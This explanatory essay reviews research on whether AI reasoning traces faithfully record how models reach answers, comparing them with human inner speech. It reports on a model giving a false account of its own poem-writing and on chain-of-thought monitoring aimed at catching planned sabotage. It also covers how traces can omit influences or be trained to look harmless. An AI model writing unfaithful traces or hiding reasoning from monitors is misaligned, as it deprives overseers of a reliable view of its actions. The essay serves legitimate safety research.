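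On fairly easy questions that mostly required recall, the probe and the forced answers were often correct near the start, long before the text revealed the answer. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together in DeepSeek-R1, while GPT-OSS showed a clearer gap between them. Stopping each trace as soon as the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy. Larger models also tended to reach their answers earlier, as Lanham's results would suggest.

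*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes a similar pattern in AIME problems. When the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers in the part of the trace before the model settled on an answer, it kept that answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered a fifth of the numbers after that point. After settling, the model often rechecked its work, but this had little or no effect on the result.

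Some rechecking may still affect the answer. A check that changes a model's answer must come before the model settles on one, so the text after that point can only contain checks that changed nothing. Boppana and colleagues found that sudden realisations and changes of direction appeared almost exclusively in traces where the model's internal confidence also shifted a great deal. Such a change in the text is therefore some evidence that the model was uncertain about the question, though the results were mixed on whether the confidence shift happened at the same moment as the change.

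Some steps also matter more than others. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), researchers replaced single steps with text from other problems. Replacing a random step lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points, while replacing a type of step that had seemed unnecessary in earlier tests lowered it by only 0.2 points. But on a logic test where each step depends closely on the others, replacing one of these steps lowered accuracy by 9 points. This fits the theory, because a model can't easily work around a missing step in a serial problem. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that written steps helped more on tests that required more serial work, though this correlation of 0.66 comes from only 15 comparisons.

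### Replacing the steps with dots

A transformer does a separate set of calculations at every token, so even meaningless text lets it do more computation. To test whether this extra computation explains the benefit of written steps, Lanham and colleagues replaced the steps with rows of dots, known as filler tokens. The dots did not improve accuracy on any of the eight tests, so the content of the steps seemed to matter.

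Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that dots can help with some problems. They trained a small transformer to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, the pairs (1, 0), (7, 3) and (2, 7) add up to (10, 10), which counts as (0, 0). The model learned to solve the problem perfectly with dots before its answer, but failed without them.

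The dots help because the model can add a different pair of items at each dot in parallel, then look for a third item that completes the sum. In the cup game, it can't compute the ball's position after the tenth swap until it has combined the first ten. Dots allow more parallel computation, but they don't carry the ball's position from the last layer back to the first. According to Pfau and colleagues, filler therefore cannot make inherently serial problems solvable. Their model also needed special training to use filler.

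More recent models can benefit from filler without such training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition problems. It solved 45% when it had to answer immediately, 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came before the answer, and about 91% when it could write out its reasoning. The extra computation that filler allows therefore provided only a small part of the benefit of writing out the reasoning. Many other models gained little from filler, and Gemini 3 Pro did much worse with it on arithmetic.

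In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what happens inside two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, as they process filler. One question was to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80). Filler helped only a little on such questions, but it raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%. By translating the models' internal states into words and numbers, the researchers recovered the unwritten intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases. When DeepSeek V3 got an addition question wrong, its internal states usually contained both numbers but not their sum.

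To check that these states affected the answer, the researchers copied the states at the filler positions from one question into another. The answer to the first question then became much more likely, so the model was using what it had computed there. But the computation looked more like a single pass spread over many positions than step-by-step work. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its solution to the equations instead, each value appeared in its internal states just before the model wrote it down.

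Filler shows that a model can do real computation while writing text that looks unhelpful. Current models may still need written steps for long serial problems, and the tasks on which researchers could read the hidden values were simple, with a few clear parts.

### Models that pass on internal states instead of words

Latent reasoning models do more of their reasoning in internal states instead of in text. In one design, the model feeds the numbers from its last layer back in as its next input, without first turning them into a word. In another, called a looped transformer, the model runs its internal state through the same block of layers several times. A model of either design could track the ball's position from one swap to the next without writing it down.

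This removes the limit that makes ordinary transformers write down their steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 latent steps of the first kind, a model's longest chain of unwritten operations can be about 1,000 times as long as when the same transformer writes tokens. Their calculation assumes that people can't interpret the internal states, but Brauer's results suggest that they may be able to interpret some, at least on simple problems.

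It is still unclear whether latent reasoning can match written reasoning on hard problems. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) reports that looped designs have begun to scale to general-purpose language models. It also describes two recent methods, LaDiR and NF-CoT, that learn by compressing written traces into internal states, so they still depend on written reasoning during training. The title of *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (June 2026) suggests that its researchers still saw a gap between the two.

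### Whether a necessary trace is an informative one

If a model can't do a task without writing, its trace must contain information that it uses. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) apply this to AI safety. The most serious misbehaviour, such as secretly sabotaging a project, probably requires long planning. A transformer can't plan at such length without writing, and because it learned to write from human text, people can usually understand what it writes. Someone who reads the trace should therefore have a good chance of noticing the plan.

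In 2025 Emmons and others used the same idea to explain why traces often fail to mention an influence on the answer. They argued that the models in these experiments could have answered without a trace, so the trace may only have justified an answer the model had already reached. Most hint tests fit this description. When Emmons and others used tasks that required a trace, monitors that read the traces detected their targets almost perfectly.

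Korbak and colleagues acknowledge limits to this argument. A model might write down the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest internally. Some harmful actions may also require little reasoning, and fewer tasks will require written reasoning as models become able to do more without it.

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found that a model's reasoning trace can be necessary for the right answer and still omit an important influence on it. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, diagnose thyroid patients from 22 facts, choosing among 10 conditions. They counted a trace as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without one. They then removed one fact at a time to see how often the model still got the answer right.

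Suppose the model is right 50% of the time with a certain fact and 40% without it. The fact must then account for at least 10 of every 50 correct answers, or 20%, so at least 20% of the traces for correct answers should mention its influence. In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence.

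The researchers tested whether the model took the patient's sex into account only at the end, and needed its trace for something else, such as converting laboratory results into familiar units. They let the model write a trace without the fact and added the fact only when it had settled on an answer. Added this late, the patient's sex had about 7% of its normal effect, and the thyroxine entry had about 14%. Both facts therefore worked mainly by changing what the model wrote, even though the model didn't write about their influence. They may have slightly influenced many steps, none of which was about them.

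This is a serious problem for the idea that a necessary trace will reveal whatever matters. But the study used harmless tasks and models with no more than 31 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently. Its findings are also compatible with the results of Emmons and others. Bürger and colleagues think the tasks in that work probably required many consecutive steps about what the monitor was looking for, and they expect traces to be informative in such cases. If they are right, a necessary trace is more likely to reveal a long plan than a bias.

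In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) question whether the text a model needs to reach its answer means what it seems to mean. They compare the model to a person whose memory disappears every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard each time. That person will write whatever helps them continue, even if it doesn't explain the solution to anyone else.

Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get 42, you multiply the first number by the fifth, the second by the fourth and so on, then add the results: 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14. Someone who has written down the first five numbers needs all of them to calculate the sixth, but the list doesn't show a reader how. They add that when a model writes "I need to reconsider this approach", the words might serve some purpose other than reconsidering.

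The Catalan example is a convincing argument that a necessary trace can be incomplete. The suggestion that ordinary words have some private meaning is more speculative. When Lanham and colleagues had another model reword the traces, accuracy stayed about the same on almost every test. If the original model had relied on private meanings of particular words, rewording should have lowered accuracy more. And when DeepSeek V3 wrote out its solution to the equations, the numbers it wrote matched the ones in its internal states. However, neither of the tested models had the intensive reasoning training that many newer models receive.

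### Training that makes traces less informative

Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, which encourages them to use words as people do. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for right answers, whether or not anyone can follow the steps they write down. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models trained with such rewards drifted from readable English. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judged in March 2026 that reinforcement learning had so far shaped the written steps less than training on human text had, but warned that much more of it could change that.

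Other rewards depend on the trace itself, as in the experiment by Baker and others. A developer might also reward short traces to save money, and the model might then leave out important steps.

Even rewards meant to make traces more faithful can backfire. *CRoS* (2026) describes training that rewarded a model if its answer changed when someone removed part of its trace, to make the answer depend on the written steps. But a model that writes little of use has to guess more, and a guess is likely to change no matter which part is removed. The models learned to write shorter traces that often failed to derive the answer. Another version rewarded models if their answers changed after someone inserted a mistake. Those models explored fewer options and corrected themselves less, which made them more likely to follow the mistake. *CRoS* proposes scrambling the trace instead, and reports that this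 improves both accuracy and faithfulness.

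## Whether the human findings carry over to AI

It is tempting to use what researchers have learned about human thought to decide how far to trust an AI model's reasoning trace. The argument might go like this:

1. People can reason without language.
2. Their inner speech is at most a partial record of their reasoning.
3. AI reasoning traces resemble inner speech.
4. So AI reasoning traces are at most a partial record of how models reach their answers.

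The conclusion is probably true, because hint tests and studies of models' internal activity support it directly. The comparison with humans adds little support, because reasoning traces differ from inner speech in ways that affect how much they record. The same comparison could also seem to support much stronger conclusions, such as that traces play no part in a model's reasoning, or that a system trained on text cannot really reason.

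### What the human evidence contributes

The cases of S.A. and G.S. support the first step for number rules and patterns. They don't clearly support it for deduction, and they don't support it for people who never had a language.

Even if people can reason without words, their inner speech might still record all of their reasoning when they do use it, so the claim that inner speech is partial needs its own evidence. Some comes from people like Abigail, who was wondering about Julio's truck without experiencing any words. More comes from mental arithmetic, where someone remembers that six sevens are forty-two but can't say how they remembered it.

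But "at most a partial record" could mean anything from a nearly complete record to a nearly empty one. Someone who does a sum aloud may say every intermediate result. So even if traces were exactly like inner speech, we wouldn't know how much a particular trace leaves out.

### What traces and inner speech have in common

Lupyan and colleagues liken the text that models write before responding to inner speech, and note that it improves performance on many tasks, though not all. In both cases, the words accompany a process that isn't made of words, since brains use electrical and chemical signals and language models use long lists of numbers. This is compatible with a language of thought. Piccinini argues in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) that some of the brain's representations share part of the structure of natural language, but that the brain doesn't process them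 digitally, as an ordinary computer would.

However, a record of a process can be accurate even if the process itself uses a different format. A shop till adds prices using electrical signals, but a receipt that lists bread at £2, cheese at £5 and a total of £7 correctly shows what determined the total.

A better reason to expect omissions, given by Barez and colleagues, is that models do many things at once. A model asked for the square root of 144 might retrieve the fact that 12 × 12 is 144, calculate the root, and match the question to similar ones from its training, in parallel. A trace usually presents a single line of argument, so it may describe only one of these routes. If researchers block one route, another may take over, which is known as the Hydra effect. Some of the direct evidence for parallel routes comes from Llama-2 7B, a small and now old model, but Barez and colleagues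 expect larger models to work the same way because these models share its basic design.

Something similar may be true of people. Hope Kean told Michalowski that language proceeds one word at a time, while reaching a logical conclusion can require thinking that is less linear.

In an appendix, Barez and colleagues compare traces with several findings about people. One comes from patients who had surgery to disconnect their brain hemispheres. The hemisphere that controls speech will explain actions that the other hemisphere started, without access to the real cause. For example, if only the silent hemisphere sees the word "stand" and the patient gets up, the patient might say they wanted to stretch.

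Barez and colleagues call this comparison speculative and warn against treating models as if they were human. The comparison does seem weak. Split-brain patients show that a fluent explanation can have no connection to the real cause, but this happens because surgery separated the half of the brain that speaks from the half that had the relevant information. That reason doesn't apply to models. In a hint test, the hint is in the prompt, and the model can draw on it while writing every word of the trace.

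The appendix also describes the error signals the brain produces when it detects a mistake, which can make a person stop and reconsider. Barez and colleagues suggest that a similar mechanism might make models' corrections more visible in their traces. They propose this as a way to improve models, so it isn't evidence about how current models work.

#### Accounts written afterwards

People and models can both give fluent accounts of things they have done. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model wrote that it had jotted down words, pictured elephants on the savanna and read the poem aloud several times, though it had no way to read anything aloud. They think the model was most likely imitating how people describe writing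 poems.

The model's false account of how it wrote its poem resembles the shoppers' explanations of why they chose a pair of stockings. The model's mistake was more basic, because it described events that had not happened, while the shoppers were wrong about what had influenced them. Both accounts were given afterwards, but a model can use the steps in a trace while it is solving a maths problem, so the same model might still write an accurate trace.

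Comșa and Shanahan also describe a case where a model's statement about itself was connected to the facts. They asked Gemini 1.0 Pro whether its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. The model cannot look up this setting, but the setting affects the text it writes. When the temperature was low, the model wrote that its recent responses had been consistent and focused, so its temperature was probably low. Comșa and Shanahan consider this a minimal form of introspection, because the setting had helped cause the correct answer. When the temperature was high, the model did not answer the same question accurately.

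Anyone who read the responses could have reached the same conclusion about the low temperature. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people explain themselves by applying general knowledge to what they can observe. A model can therefore be right about itself without special access to its own calculations.

### Traces as written working

The most important difference between people and AI models is that a model uses its own reasoning trace as input, and needs to do so to solve some long problems. People depend less on inner speech, since those who report little of it switch between types of arithmetic problem as well as others do.

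Barez and colleagues discuss the view that, on hard tasks, a trace is the calculation itself in readable form, rather than a report on a hidden one. If so, a trace is better compared to the working that someone writes on paper. A person who multiplies 47 by 36 might write 282 and 1,410, then add them to get 1,692. Kean and colleagues suggest that words, like digits and diagrams, sometimes help people by letting them store intermediate results outside the reasoning process.

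Written working is incomplete too. The page doesn't show why the person decided to multiply, for example, but the person still used the numbers on it to get the answer. Similarly, a trace can be necessary and still leave out an important influence, as the traces for the thyroid diagnoses did.

Models learn mostly from text. This makes their traces easier to read, but it gives them many explanations to imitate, such as poets' accounts of reading drafts aloud or the school method of carrying the 1. A model can repeat these explanations whether or not they match what it did.

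Another difference, according to Barez and colleagues, is that a developer can train a model to separate what it says from what it thinks, even by accident, while people don't normally receive such training. They argue that it is fair to expect faithful traces from models even though people often rationalise their own choices, partly because people can check important human decisions against documents and other evidence, and partly because researchers can examine a model's internal activity in ways that would be unacceptable with a person.

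If a developer rewards a model for harmless-looking reasoning traces, those traces could become much less informative than a person's inner speech. This is a serious problem for the analogy, because we can't learn from studies of people how uninformative the traces might become.

### Whether models keep language and reasoning apart

The human evidence depends on a language network that shows little activity during many kinds of reasoning. Researchers have not found an equally clear division between language and reasoning in language models, though they have found some signs of one.

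*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* looked for circuits in five models. A circuit is a small part of a model, generally no more than 5% of it, that can perform a task even when researchers disable everything else. The study compared circuits for five tasks about the form of language, such as grammar, with circuits for five tasks that require more than form, such as reasoning or knowledge of facts. If models had a single language network, the circuits for the form tasks should have shared many parts, but they did not overlap especially much. However, a circuit for one form task did better at the other form tasks than at tasks involving reasoning or facts. Models may therefore handle language and reasoning somewhat differently without having a separate region for each.

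*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) describes a 2024 study by AlKhamissi and others, who adapted the method neuroscientists use to find a person's language network to identify a set of units in language models. Disabling these units made the models much worse at language tasks. This suggests that models may have something like a language network. To show that reasoning is separate from it, researchers would also have to find that the models can still reason when these units are disabled.

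Researchers have also damaged models to imitate aphasia. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) proposes that models damaged in chosen places can stand in for patients in experiments. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) finds that damaging different types of component causes different language problems, but warns against equating those components with brain areas. According to *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers still disagree about how to interpret such parallels. Models also have a lot of redundancy, which protects them from severe effects of damage.

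The AI counterpart of S.A. would be a damaged model that could no longer tell from a sentence who splashed whom but could still find rules in lists of numbers. Such a model would show that language and reasoning can be separate in an artificial system. If they were separate in many models that nobody had designed that way, the separation might be a natural result of what the two tasks require. Kean and colleagues raise this possibility, along with the alternative that the separation in humans is an accident of evolution.

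In *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language*, Dolan (2026) quotes Kean as saying that the human brain's arrangement need not be "the only architecture capable of supporting complex thought", and that artificial systems may achieve similar abilities in very different ways. If she is right, even fully understanding how S.A. reasons would not tell us how a language model does.

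### A dispute about learning to reason from text

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) use the human findings to argue that people should judge a model's language and reasoning separately. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional linguistic competence, which is using language to do things in the world. Formal competence includes knowing to say "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", not "is asleep", even though the singular "bedroom" is closer to the verb. Functional competence also requires abilities that are not specific to language, such as reasoning and understanding what other people want.

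A model can be good at language and still reason badly. Mahowald and colleagues describe models that could recognise the construction in "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but had trouble inferring that the semantics is better after reading that the syntax is better. They warn against assuming that a model that writes well must also think well, or that a model that reasons badly must be a poor model of language.

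Mahowald and colleagues also suggested that models might need separate mechanisms for the two kinds of competence, as people seem to have. Developers could build in these mechanisms, or the mechanisms might emerge during training. As evidence of a gap, they pointed to GPT-3, which could add two-digit numbers but had trouble with three-digit ones. Models have since overcome failures like this, but Mahowald and colleagues had never claimed that text-trained models could not learn to reason. They accepted that text contains enough information for a model to acquire much of functional competence, and that a system without separate mechanisms could behave like one that had them.

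Lupyan and colleagues reject applying this distinction to models. They agree that making a verb match its noun and diagnosing a patient probably involve different mechanisms. But they say this doesn't make a model's ability to diagnose patients independent of language, since training on language produced that ability. In their view, a model that gets good enough at predicting text learns much about the world the text describes.

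Some researchers propose testing this by comparing systems trained on language with systems trained only on other kinds of data. They predict that systems without language could match many animal abilities but would struggle with analogies and with understanding other minds. They also caution against comparing models and people too strictly, because models learn from far more language than anyone could read or hear.

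Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate how a system acquires an ability from how it uses it. A model might learn medicine from text, then make diagnoses with circuits that contribute little to grammar. Lupyan and colleagues would then be right that the ability came from language, and Mahowald and colleagues would be right that it differs from skill with language. The remaining dispute is whether good reasoning requires mechanisms separate from those for language, and the evidence from circuits is too mixed to settle it.

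Even researchers who emphasise the separation can give language a large role. Joshua Tenenbaum, who worked on both Mahowald's paper and Kean's, writes in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026) that there is far more to intelligence than language, but he also calls language a medium of thought for long-term planning and problem solving. This doesn't contradict the results from S.A. and G.S., who solved short puzzles on paper, but it is a reason not to extend those results to every kind of thinking.

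### Computer-checked proofs

Kean and colleagues write that models trained only on language can struggle with formal reasoning, but do much better when they translate a problem into formal logic and pass it to a separate theorem-proving program. This fits their view that ordinary sentences are too ambiguous for logic. But the strongest AI systems are no longer well described as struggling with formal reasoning. In 2026, AI systems trained largely on text produced computer-checked proofs of new mathematical results, some on problems mathematicians had long failed to solve.

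To check a proof by computer, someone must write it in a formal language with exact rules. A program then tests whether each step follows from earlier ones. For example, to prove that two odd numbers always add up to an even number, we can write them as 2*a* + 1 and 2*b* + 1, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Their sum is 2*a* + 2*b* + 2, which equals 2(*a* + *b* + 1) and is therefore even. The program rejects a proof with a missing or invalid step, no matter how persuasive it sounds.

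The proofs are therefore strong evidence against the idea that text-trained systems can only imitate the style of reasoning. They don't show that predicting text is enough to produce the ability to write such proofs, because developers also train models in other ways and give them tools. They also don't show that the models reason in English, since a formal proof language isn't a natural language.

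A valid proof also doesn't show that the model's reasoning trace is faithful, because it establishes that the theorem is true, not how the model found the proof. A model could prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even by reproducing a textbook proof, by calculating that 3 + 5 and 7 + 9 are both even and then looking for the reason, or by working through the algebra. The checking program would accept the same proof in all three cases. Conversely, a faithful trace could record a series of mistakes that never led to a proof.

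Once a program has checked a model's proof, mathematicians can rely on the theorem without knowing how the model found the proof. A doctor has no such program for checking a model's diagnosis, and may need to know whether the model based it on the patient's symptoms or on something irrelevant in the records. The model's ability to prove theorems, however strong, doesn't show which it used.
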